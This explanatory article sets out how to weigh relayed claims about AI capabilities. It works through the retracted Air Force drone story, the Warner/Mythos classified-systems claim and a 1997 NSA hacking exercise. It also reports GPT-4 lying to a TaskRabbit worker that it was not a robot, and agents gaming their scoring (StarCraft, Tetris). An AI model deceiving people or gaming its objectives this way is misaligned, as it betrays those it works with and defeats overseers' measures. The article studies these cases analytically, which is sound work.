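# Evidence standards for AI capability claims relayed by officials and intelligence agencies

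## What makes a claim about an AI's abilities checkable

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do, or has done, a particular thing. Some capability claims come with published tests that anyone can repeat. Many reach the public as relayed claims, made by someone who did not observe the event, such as an official quoting a colleague or a newspaper summarising a leaked draft. Governments and companies must often decide how to respond to relayed claims without seeing the underlying records, as in June 2026, when a US senator said that an AI had broken into classified systems. The study of evidence standards concerns how much weight a relayed claim deserves and what an outsider would need in order to check it.

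### The Air Force drone story

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a London conference on the future of air combat held by the Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body. In *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, the Society's own account of the event, Robinson and Bridgewater report that Hamilton described training an AI in simulation to fly a drone against anti-aircraft missile sites. The AI earned points for destroying sites, but a human operator had the final say on each strike and sometimes said no. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said. He said that after further training took away points for killing the operator, the AI destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

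The story spread worldwide within days. On 2 June the Society corrected its page. According to PolitiFact, Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he told the Society, adding that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible (BBC, *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*). The Air Force also denied running any such simulation.

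A listener can ask separately whether the event in a story like this happened, under what conditions it happened, and what it implies about other systems elsewhere.

The answer to the first question is no, according to the man who told the story. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had wondered about this too. He said in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn* (2023) that his first reaction was to ask "what actually happened?"

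The conditions of the supposed test were dropped early as the story spread. Channel 4 pointed out that the operator and the tower were imaginary even in Hamilton's original telling. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes a popular tweet which said that the Air Force had trained a drone and that the AI "started attacking the human operators". The word "simulation" appeared only in an attached screenshot. The story also left unclear whether the AI had found its tactic by trial and error or had followed a script, which would be much less notable.

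Hamilton did not back down on the third question, with good reason. Scharre told DefenseScoop that AI systems that learn by trial and error often do surprising things, usually because they take their instructions literally or find a loophole in the scoring. He mentioned a Tetris program that paused the game just before the last brick fell so that it could never lose. But we need more facts to apply a simulation result to a real aircraft. Steve Wright, an aerospace engineer at the University of the West of England, told the BBC that designers guard against this danger by adding a second, conventionally programmed computer that can cut off the first. So even a real event in a simulator might have told us little about drones in service, and an invented event is no evidence, however plausible. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, noticed how easily people switched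 from asking whether the event had happened to asking whether it could. After the retraction, he said, they decided that "it could have happened".

Provenance is the record of who observed an event, who passed it on, and in what words. It would have settled the matter on the first day. A radio station, 98.7 The River (2023), gave its listeners a fairly good record of where the story came from. The station got it from a Twitter user, who got it from the Society's summary of Hamilton's talk. The chain was complete back to Hamilton, but he was not describing anything that anyone had observed.

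*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes, taken where possible from the researchers who were there. In one, Jakob Foerster describes training AI agents to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The agents' scores rose, but when the team looked at the play, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they had control, at which point the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. The team changed the boundary rules to stop this. The story has roughly the same moral as the drone story, but it has a named observer, a named game, a known scoring rule and a repair, which is enough for a sceptic to try to reproduce it.

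### The threat model

Security specialists typically set out the conditions for a claim about hacking in a threat model, which describes an attacker (goal, starting access, knowledge, tools, time and help) and the target's defences. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders privileged access to AI, recommends threat models to help decision-makers see whether a new capability poses a realistic threat, and under what conditions. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) criticises AI developers for routinely leaving their assumptions about the attacker unstated. He proposes that before testing a model, they state the attacker's technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers similarly commit to an analysis plan before a trial begins.

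To see why the parts matter, take an invented headline: "AI takes over company network in two hours."

Starting access is what the attacker has at the outset, such as a network login or the source code. An AI that starts with an employee's password has skipped what may be the hardest step, but the headline would also fit an AI that started with no access. Information from the testers can also make the task easier. If the testers gave the AI a map of the network or told it which program had a flaw, its search was far easier than that of a real attacker, who does not know whether there is anything to find.

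A checkable claim also states how much time and how many attempts the AI had. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a test of AI agents on simulated networks, allowed 150 steps for breaking into a website and 500 for moving on through the machines behind it, with a limit of two hours per task, and reported success within three tries. The scores change if any of these limits change, which is one reason *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) calls for the design, scoring and difficulty of such tests to be open to inspection.

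A model that fails most of its attempts can still be likely to succeed if an attacker can retry. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. At the earlier version's rate, if each attempt is independent, an attacker would succeed at least once about 66% of the time with three attempts (1 − 0.7³) and about 97% of the time with ten.

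Whether an attacker gets ten tries depends on the defenders. A failed attempt on an unwatched network has no consequences, but on a watched one it may set off an alarm and end the attack. The security firm Irregular tested an OpenAI model in September 2026 and published the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model averaged 100% on the tasks in finding and exploiting flaws and 52% on the evasion tasks, and it had no success in that test against fully hardened targets. One official could truthfully quote the first result and another the last, and they would give their audiences opposite ideas of the model.

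Finally, a checkable claim needs a baseline, meaning what the same attacker could achieve without this model by using other models, ordinary tools or skilled people. If a competent human with free software would also have taken the network in two hours, the result mostly shows how weak the network was. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), for example, acknowledged that GPT-4 could speed up some parts of a hacker's work but concluded that it did not improve on existing tools for scouting, exploiting or moving through a network. Zhang warns, however, that estimates of added risk can mislead because they need a shared baseline, which evaluators often struggle to establish.

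### Finding a flaw, exploiting it, reaching the goal

The verb in a hacking claim needs the same care. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, an exploit is a working way to use that flaw, and the attacker's goal is a further result, such as a stolen file, a disabled power station or a ransom. An attack can stall at any point. Some flaws are useless to an attacker because another protection blocks access to them, and a working exploit may only give control of an unimportant machine that is still many steps from the data.

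The claim that "the AI can hack" is hard to check because it doesn't specify which stages of an attack the AI can carry out, how much human help it gets, or how strong the target's defences are. Outside experts hired by OpenAI found, for example, that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the program was short enough for it to read in one go, but did badly at building exploits for them. Later models do far better, and OpenAI now distinguishes between the stages in its own rules. A model reaches the company's "Critical" level for cyber risk if it can find serious unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a whole attack of a new kind on a hardened target, given only a stated goal. Both criteria specify the human help and the strength of the defences.

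### Human help: GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

Human help means the choices, tools, corrections and expertise that people supply while the AI works. People who retell a claim are more likely to leave out this help than any other detail. The best-known case dates from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4.

In the popular version, GPT-4 encountered a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve it. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it was a person with poor eyesight. Vice wrote that the model had deceived a real human "in order to get what it wanted done", but admitted that some details were unclear. Journalists had little information because OpenAI's report gave the episode five bullet points, none of which mentioned a researcher.

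The evaluators later published their log as ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*. OpenAI had given their non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), early access to the model. The researchers began by telling GPT-4 that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted an account with 2Captcha, a paid puzzle-solving service, and that its task was to hire a human to open one. So hiring somebody was the researchers' idea, not the model's. They also supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name, a phone number and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 had no web browser, so a researcher read its commands, did the clicking and typing, and wrote back what the page showed. The researcher was "fairly forgiving" when a command was ambiguous.

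The worker opened the account. When GPT-4 tried to log in, another CAPTCHA appeared, and the model proposed passing it to a second copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. The researcher replaced that line with one pointing out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then sent the worker a screenshot and got an answer. When one more CAPTCHA appeared, the worker asked for the first time, jokingly, whether GPT-4 was a robot. Nobody suggested GPT-4's reply. It wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, and then gave the one about its eyesight. The worker solved that CAPTCHA too, but it had timed out by then, plausibly because working through a human was so slow, and the researcher ended the run before GPT-4 got into the account.

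The log supports a narrower claim than the one in the headlines. Given the plan, the account, the money and a hint, GPT-4 came up with its own lie to keep a helper helping. That is still worth knowing, and Dharna and colleagues, who stress the "heavy human scaffolding", also treat the lie as the model's choice. The help was legitimate, since ARC Evals gave it to explore abilities just beyond the reach of models at the time. In its later tests, ARC stepped in only to get around a model's refusals. But a test with help doesn't show what the model does alone. OpenAI's report included ARC's preliminary finding on that from the start, which was that the versions it tested were "ineffective" at copying themselves and acquiring resources without people.

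### How retelling weakens evidence

The cost of passing a story along can be put in numbers. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(report | event happened) ÷ P(report | event did not happen)

A ratio of 1 means that the report is worthless, since you would be just as likely to hear it either way. Otherwise you multiply the odds you gave the claim beforehand by the ratio, and the result is the odds you should give it now. (How well officials judge such odds in practice is a separate matter.)

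Suppose the original observer is perfectly reliable, but each person who passes the message on has a 20% chance of garbling it. Half of all garbled messages report that the event happened, whether or not it did. These numbers are invented to illustrate the effect.

After one relay, the message is intact with probability 0.8. If the event happened, you hear that it did with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If it did not happen, you hear that it did only through garbling, with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. The chance of an intact message falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 after two relays and to about 0.41 after four. The last column of the table assumes the listener gave the claim a 10% chance before hearing the report.

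| Relays | Message intact | Report if event happened | Report if it did not | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.18 | about 4.6 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.30 | about 2.4 | 21% |

With no relays at all, the perfect observer's word would have settled it.

Real garbling is less regular. The TaskRabbit story picked up errors in more than one direction. Business Insider (2023) called the outside evaluator "OpenAI's Alignment Research Center", while Futurism reported that the model had been told to hide that it was a robot, which the log contradicts. If errors favour the more exciting version, so that garbled messages assert the event 90% of the time instead of half, the ratio after four relays drops to about 1.8.

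Two observers who saw the event independently, each one relay away from you, give a combined ratio of 9 × 9 = 81, but ten news sites that copied the same web page add no evidence beyond the page itself. Much of the drone coverage was copied in this way, and without provenance a reader cannot tell copies from independent reports. Provenance can also recover the evidence lost through relaying, because it lets you go back to the observer, as anyone can now do with the TaskRabbit log.

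### Which stories people repeat

The calculation so far assumes that somebody would have passed the message on regardless of its content. In practice, people repeat dramatic successes and leave out failures. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its GPT-4 report that the examples there were "cherry picked" to illustrate particular concerns. ARC had also tested whether GPT-4 could run a phishing attack, set up a language model on a new server and hide its traces. People outside the field remember the story about eyesight, but hardly any of them remember those other tests or the overall finding that the model could not do the job.

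Selective reporting can ruin evidence even when every word of the report is accurate. In another invented example, a strong model succeeds at some attack in 50% of attempts and a weak one in 5%. If the testers announce a single attempt in advance and it works, the strong model was 10 times as likely as the weak one to produce that result. If they instead make 20 attempts and report only that the attack worked, the ratio falls to about 1.6, because the strong model is almost certain to succeed at least once and the weak one does so with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A report of three successes in ten attempts is therefore much more useful than a report that the model "broke in".

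Even well-documented anecdotes can be a biased sample. Dharna and colleagues checked their anecdotes carefully but chose them for being surprising, so the collection is solid evidence that such things happen but poor evidence of how often. Selection also affects corrections, which are duller than the stories they correct. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that retracting a story is "far, far harder" than publishing one, and in the drone case the speaker himself had corrected the story within days.

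## June 2026: a senator says an AI broke into classified systems

On 11 June 2026, the US Senate Banking Committee held an open hearing on artificial intelligence. Its official notice, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses: a lawyer from a technology trade group and three people from policy institutes. None came from an intelligence agency. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, said at the hearing that Anthropic's model Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and "not in weeks but in hours". Finley (2026) reported for the Associated Press (AP), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, that Warner attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, General Joshua Rudd. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps to protect the government's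 secret networks, while Cyber Command is the military's hacking force. Warner is vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the spy agencies, so he was in a position to hear such things.

He was arguing that AI developers should have to submit their models for testing before release. Nine days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before the public gets them, but only if the developer agrees. Warner complained in *Warner Statement on Trump’s AI Executive Order* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". The day before the hearing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for compulsory tests and audits of AI models, patterned on aircraft safety rules, according to *Senate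 Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence* (Huamani, 2026).

The fullest printed version of Warner's remark appears in a technology newsletter article, Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America*, not in an official transcript. In that version, Warner introduces Mythos by saying "thank God it was Anthropic". After the sentence about classified systems, he warns against relying on "a less ethical CEO" and "plain voluntary testing alone". He used the break-in to illustrate his point that a careful company happened to build this model and let the government try it, but the next company might not.

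Warner identified his source by office, not by name, and said that the person "came and said" this. Later accounts describe a private conversation between the two men, but the words would fit a briefing to a whole committee equally well. If it was a committee briefing, several other senators would have heard the original claim and could help check it. The printed quotation also has an ellipsis straight after "hours", which leaves out whatever Warner said next. The rest gives no date, no list of systems and no description of what the AI had to work with.

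Rudd probably didn't watch the test himself either. The people who ran it would have reported to their superiors, and someone would have summarised the result for him. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* points out that the Senate had confirmed him only in March, by 71 votes to 29, after a career in special operations. Several senators opposed him because he had no direct experience of signals intelligence or cyber operations. This makes it easier to imagine an error in which technical staff write that a model found exploitable flaws in a system, and a general or a senator says that the model broke in. It is no reason to think that Rudd made anything up.

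### From a quotation to a "confirmation"

The Economist printed Warner's remark on 14 June, in an article about the order of 12 June that had led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models. Few people noticed it for about a week. Over the weekend of 20 and 21 June, social media users shared the quotation under the caption "BREAKING: NSA confirms", although the NSA had confirmed nothing. Virtual Uncle found that some early posts said Mythos had broken into "classified test systems", although Warner's sentence did not include the word "test". It also found that other posts dropped the word again, which made the event sound like a live breach. Some readers concluded that Mythos had hacked the NSA itself, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

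News sites also changed the claim, mostly in small ways, including how many systems it covered. Mishra (2026), in *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours*, a short item for the news app Inshorts, dropped "almost" from the headline and sent readers to the Russian state broadcaster RT for more. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* kept "almost" but narrowed the claim to NSA systems. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reported that Mythos had penetrated nearly every classified system "it was tested against". That may well be what Rudd meant, but it is a much smaller claim. It would be true if the NSA tried Mythos on five systems and it got into four, which would tell us little about the government's many other classified systems.

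Two articles also misreported the setting or Warner's role in ways that made a passing remark look like formal evidence. Security Affairs' *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* placed the remark at a hearing of the Intelligence Committee, where an NSA chief might well give evidence. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* called Warner "another witness" to the model's powers, though he had not seen them himself and was not on the witness list.

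The most consequential addition was the date of the test, which Tom's Hardware gave as 11 June, the day before the order. It reported that Rudd's words therefore seemed to supply the order's "missing context". But 11 June was also the day Warner spoke, at a hearing that began at ten in the morning. For the date to be right, the NSA would have had to attack almost all of its classified systems, tell Rudd, and have Rudd tell Warner, all before Warner spoke. Tom's Hardware may have inherited the mistake, which also appears in Henderson's *NSA chief reportedly says Anthropic's Mythos AI breached classified systems in hours*, a summary on a news aggregator. Henderson's source was a post on the forum Hacker News that linked to a page on bankwatch.ca.

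The wrong date made it look as if a frightening test on Thursday had led to a ban on Friday. In August, Warner and four Democratic colleagues wrote to the administration about its handling of new AI models (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) links the order to an undisclosed security concern that officials later described as a "narrow jailbreak finding". (A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block.) So the senator who made the classified-systems claim famous signed a letter that gives a different explanation of the order. The test may still have affected the mood in Washington, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

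### The corrections

The first correction came from Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, who had reported Warner's words accurately. On 21 June he wrote on X that it would be "a mistake to read that literally, I think", and that the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions". He had used the line to convey how potent the model was, and he regretted leaving out caveats.

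"I think" and "surely" mark this as an informed guess. A day later, Tom's Hardware reported as fact that the NSA had paired Mythos with "other defensive tools under highly specific simulated environmental conditions". Joshi had not mentioned defensive tools or a simulation.

Joshi later added that an official had told him Warner had misunderstood. If so, the error arose between Rudd and Warner, and Rudd may have made quite a modest claim. But it matters a great deal whether Warner misunderstood the verb, the number of systems or the kind of test, and the official's reported remark doesn't make that clear.

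The most informative correction is Finley's AP report of 23 June, in which an anonymous US official said that Anthropic had worked with intelligence agencies to test Mythos on government systems. The tests were part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos to find and fix flaws in important software. The official said that the model had identified "certain vulnerabilities" within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

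The official's carefully limited statement would be true if Mythos exploited the flaws a day later, tried and failed, or was never asked to try. Finley attributes nothing to the official about how many systems had flaws or whether Rudd said what Warner reported. The word "classified" in the AP headline also goes a little beyond the text, where the official speaks of "highly sensitive and secure" systems.

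Coverage of this correction distorted it in turn. The on-page headline of Euronews' *Anthropic's Mythos AI found flaws in classified US systems within hours* (2026) matched AP on the finding of flaws but changed the single official to "officials". In the version Euronews prepared for social media, the AI had "cracked" the systems, which was the reading the official had warned against.

The corrections need the same scrutiny as Warner's claim. Finley does not explain how his official knew about the test, and the official could have taken part in it or only read a summary. Outsiders can't tell whether Finley and Joshi relied on the same official. If they did, the two corrections come from a single source. Warner wanted a vivid example, and the official may also have had a motive, because officials who look after secret networks have reason to prefer "found flaws" to "broke in".

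The phrase "red-team exercise", meaning an authorised attack on one's own systems to find weaknesses, is poorly sourced. The CyberSec Guru noted that The Economist's account did not use it, yet VPNCentral's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Reportedly Broke Into NSA Classified Systems During Test* credited The Economist with an "authorized red-team evaluation". International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* described a "red team drill" without giving a source, and Straight Arrow relied on that article. After the AP report, The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) also called the event a red-team exercise, although AP had written only of a "testing exercise". The official in the AP report supports the claim that the government had authorised the test. But a test can consist of searching for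 flaws and recording them, whereas a red team usually tries to break in.

The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to AP. As of early December 2026, no public statement by Rudd or the NSA describing the test had emerged, and Warner had not publicly clarified his remark. This silence is weak evidence about the claim, because secret agencies tend not to discuss weaknesses in their networks whether a story is right or wrong.

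### Which Mythos, and with whose help?

Warner said only "Mythos", which by then could mean either of two models. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and released Mythos 5 in June, alongside Fable 5, a version for the general public with more safeguards. TechRadar identified the tested model as Mythos Preview, and VPNCentral identified it as Mythos 5. The NSA had access to both. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June.

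The timing makes Mythos Preview the more likely model. According to The CyberSec Guru, Axios reported in April that the NSA was using it mainly to scan its own environments for exploitable flaws. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, only two days before Warner spoke, which leaves little time to test its restricted sibling, Mythos 5, report the results and give a briefing. Still, the government had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so the NSA could also have had early access to Mythos 5.

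The meaning of the claim depends on which model the agency tested. If it tested the Preview, dozens of companies had had access to an equally powerful tool since April, and the result concerned an older model than those in the June order. If it tested Mythos 5, the public had just received a closely related model, separated from the tested one only by safeguards.

It is also unclear how much people helped the model. Tom's Hardware cites a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, adapting Mythos to particular operations. If engineers like these prepared the test, it shows what Mythos can do with its developer's help. Adrian Sanabria, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), said that all the evidence he had seen since the model's release indicated that it needs an expert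 to direct it towards significant flaws. He had not seen the NSA's results either, so his comment is a reason to ask about human help but doesn't establish how much there was.

### Four events that fit the same sentence

At least four quite different events could have ended up as Warner's sentence. They differ mainly in starting access.

| What may have happened | What Mythos started with | What it would have achieved in hours | What it would imply for policy |
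|---|---|---|---|
| Attack from outside | No access | Crossed from an outside network into secret ones | Treat it as an emergency, and assume that a hostile state with a similar model could do the same |
| Red team already inside | A login or a machine on the network | Spread from one foothold to many systems | Divide networks into sealed parts and watch for insiders and stolen logins |
| Attack on a replica | A copy of the network, perhaps with nobody guarding it | Defeated the copy | Fix the shared flaws, then repeat the test against real defenders |
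| Search of supplied source code | The text of the programs | Found flaws, without necessarily using any | Repair the flaws, give defenders such models and guard the code against theft |

The viral posts assumed an attack from outside, usually a hostile one. Everything said by the official quoted by the AP counts against a hostile breach. An authorised test that began outside is still possible, but it would be remarkable, because agencies normally keep classified networks separate from the public internet. Jake Williams, another specialist IANS consulted, called the attack surface of classified networks "ridiculously low because you first have to get on the network". If Mythos got onto the network without help, that was the main news, and it is odd that no version of the story mentions it.

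Exercises that start inside the network are more common. Testers often assume that an attacker already has some access, perhaps through a bribed employee or a stolen password, and examine how far the intruder could get. "Broke into" would then fairly describe what followed, and the result would be alarming because spies do recruit insiders. But that description would leave out the step that Williams considers the hardest.

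Virtual Uncle calls the replica network "the credible reading" but gives no source for it. It is credible in that a cautious agency might hesitate to let an AI attack live classified systems. A replica can share every software flaw of the original and still be easier to attack, because it may lack the guards, the alarms and the ad hoc changes that staff make over the years. The value of such a result depends on how faithful the copy was, which outsiders don't know.

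A search of source code best fits the official's words about identifying vulnerabilities. It also fits the purpose of Project Glasswing and, more loosely, Axios's report that the NSA was scanning its own environments. It is the worst fit for Warner's claim that the AI broke into classified systems, because finding a flaw does not mean exploiting it, and a foreign hacker would rarely have the source code.

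The part of Warner's sentence that impressed people most, "not in weeks but in hours", barely helps distinguish these cases. Software can read code or attack a replica in hours, and if it can break into a live network at all, that might take hours too. To illustrate with invented numbers, a reader might start by giving the outside attack a 5% chance, the inside red team 30%, the replica 25% and the code search 40%. If the chance of hearing "hours" is 50% for the outside attack, 80% for the red team and the replica, and 90% for the code search, multiplying each pair of numbers and rescaling to total 100% gives about 3%, 29%, 24% and 44%. None of the probabilities changes by as much as four percentage points. A log entry showing that Mythos began with an ordinary employee's login would help far more.

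"Hours" is also vague. It may or may not include the time people spent setting up the test, and it may not reflect the total work done, since a hundred copies of a model running in parallel for five hours do 500 hours of work. Warner also did not explain what would have taken weeks. Straight Arrow took this to mean the same job done by a team of people, which is the natural reading, but there is no published figure for how long the NSA's own testers need for these systems.

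The words "almost all" may be more revealing. To attack nearly every live classified system in the US government, testers would need permission from many agencies, and each attack could disrupt secret work. If Warner's words are close to what Rudd said, they probably referred to the systems in a limited test, or to a search that could cover many systems without touching them, such as one through code. This inference rests on the difficulty of attacking so many live systems, which a determined government could have overcome.

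### What follows for policy

Warner's own proposal still makes sense under nearly every interpretation of the claim. Whether Mythos broke into live networks or only found flaws in code, the government learned something important about its own systems because a developer let it test a model. Under the June order, another developer could have refused. The argument for the proposal depends only on such tests producing useful information, and the AP official acknowledged that they do.

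Keeping a model away from foreigners, or from everybody, needs the stronger premise that the model gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Neither Warner nor the official compared Mythos with another model. Finley quotes a letter in which more than 100 cybersecurity specialists and executives told the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". If they are right, a ban takes one tool from defenders while attackers use others. But if several models could do what Mythos did to classified systems, those systems are also in more danger than the headlines suggested, and no action against one company would protect them.

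### Why the claim still deserves attention

This story differs from the one about a drone killing its operator, which never happened. Here an official confirmed that a test took place and that it found flaws in highly secure systems within hours. Even on the most modest account, an AI could find weaknesses that quickly in a system that an intelligence agency considered well protected.

Rudd was also well placed to know, because his job gives him access to the results. The claim embarrasses the organisations he leads, since the NSA is supposed to help keep such systems safe. People sometimes exaggerate their own weaknesses, for instance when they want a larger budget, but less often than they exaggerate their strengths. Warner made the statement in an open hearing and named the office it came from, so Rudd could easily have contradicted him.

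The NSA's actions are better evidence than anyone's statements. In February the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, yet Axios reported in April that it was still using Mythos Preview, and The Next Web reported in June that it still had permission to use Mythos on classified networks. An agency does not usually go to such trouble for a tool that achieves little, so this is good evidence that the NSA finds Mythos useful. However, the NSA could have had the same reason to keep a very useful bug-finder as a model that breaks into everything. Public tests had also shown by then that Mythos was unusually good at attacking computer systems.

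It is also plausible that classified systems are vulnerable. IANS notes that they often run old or custom-built software that is difficult to modernise. Their owners rely on isolation to keep attackers away from flaws they cannot quickly repair. A model that finds such flaws in hours makes isolation more important and any gap in it more dangerous.

The IANS specialists therefore recommended stricter isolation for systems that are hard to update, better detection of intruders, and expert checks on whether attackers could reach and exploit the flaws an AI reports. These steps are worth taking under all four readings. The people who run a network can start on them without knowing what Warner meant by "broke into", but a government deciding who may use the model needs to know what he meant.

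## 1997: a secret exercise shows the Pentagon's networks can be broken into

In June 1998, 28 years before Warner repeated what the head of the NSA had told him, an earlier head of the agency told senators in person that his staff had broken into US military networks. They had done so the year before, playing hackers working for hostile states in an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. The Pentagon kept most of the details secret but used the result to argue for new defences. Enough records have since come out to compare the public claims with what happened in the exercise.

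### The attack

The most detailed account is Kaplan (2016), *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military*, an excerpt from his book *Dark Territory*. Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan came up with the idea for the exercise. Before becoming the NSA's director, he had run an Air Force centre that kept finding hackers in military networks, but few senior officers had cared. Getting permission for a real attack took him a year. The defence secretary had to consent in writing, and the lawyers insisted that the team use only equipment and software that anyone could buy, and none of the NSA's secret tools.

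The team's 25 members spent three and a half months studying the networks and choosing targets, then attacked on Monday 9 June. The organisers had set aside two weeks, but the team finished in four days. On the first day it got into the National Military Command Center, which would pass on the president's orders in a war. Most of the officers running the servers there did not notice.

Much of this was easy because many computers had no password or had one such as "12345". The hardest target was the server of the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate, so a team member phoned the office, said he was from the Pentagon's IT department, and got the password from the person who answered. The team only left a marker in most systems to show it had been there, but in some it altered messages, deleted files or reformatted hard drives. It also intercepted an email in which one targeted officer told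 his commander, "I don't trust my command-control."

### What the attackers started with

*Information Systems Security*, a chapter of a 1999 National Academies Press study of military computing, reports that the team received no inside information and took all its methods from open, unclassified research. The team exploited common weaknesses, including guessable passwords, badly configured systems and sensitive details that military sites had posted on public web pages.

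But Kaplan adds that two NSA attachés, one inside the Pentagon and one at a Pacific Command facility in Hawaii, searched the rubbish for passwords and found some. A hacker in Pyongyang could not have done that without an agent on site. Neither account gives the number of break-ins that depended on passwords found this way.

The limit on tools also made the attackers, who tested the security of new military equipment for a living, sound more ordinary than they were. In a statement printed in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Cyber Attack* (1998), Minihan wrote that a "moderately sophisticated adversary" could cause considerable damage with fewer than 30 people and a nominal amount of money. His estimate leaves out the cost of training such people. But he also told the senators that a real enemy would have taken more time, used every tool it had and ignored the law.

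It also matters whether the team attacked classified networks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack*, published in October 1999, the rules allowed only unclassified government systems as targets. If so, the result is weak evidence about the kind of system in Warner's claim. But the article is wrong about other parts of the exercise, so this detail needs a better source.

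### What the team broke into and what the organisers assumed

Only part of Eligible Receiver involved hacking. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) describes a third part that had not been public before. Martelle wrote the briefing for the National Security Archive, a non-governmental research group at George Washington University.

| Part of the exercise | What people did | What the organisers assumed |
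|---|---|---|
| Power grids and 911 emergency lines in eight cities and on Oahu | Played a tabletop game based on studies of how easy such attacks might be | That the attacks would work |
| Military telephone, fax and computer networks | Broke into real systems and disrupted some of them | That the intruders were foreign |
| Terrorist attacks, hostage-taking and the hijacking of a ship | Played roles and wrote fictional reports | That the hackers' successes had helped the terrorists |

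*A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* (Sobczak, 2015) quotes a Joint Staff document's claim that the United States "has experienced multiple electronic attacks on many power systems". The document is genuine, but the attacks it describes were fictional, and someone who found that page on its own could easily take it for a record of real events. It is also unclear how much of the third part anyone acted out. Martelle writes that role-players carried out a "real-world hijacking-at-sea", but his list of documents describes the slides about the ship as "relating entirely fictional events".

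Journalists soon stopped distinguishing between the parts of the exercise. Route Fifty's *Federal agency leaders fall behind hackers in security expertise* (1998) described the theft of military data and the loss of power systems as parts of the same attack. The Los Angeles Times went further, reporting that the team had "secretly penetrated computers that control electrical grids" in Los Angeles, Washington and other cities, and had broken into 911 networks. In Kaplan's account, nobody attacked those systems, and Washington was not one of the eight cities in the game.

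### How officials used the result

The evidence presented within the Pentagon was good. A few weeks after the exercise, Brigadier General John Campbell briefed senior officials, and Captain Michael Sare, the head of the Red Team, showed them photographs of password lists from the bins and played recordings of officers reading their passwords to strangers. John Hamre, the new deputy secretary of defence, attended. He distrusted the NSA and had tried to cut its secret budget. When Minihan had briefed him on the subject shortly before the exercise, he had replied, "Ken, you're giving me a headache." This time he asked who was in charge of fixing the problem, and nobody knew.

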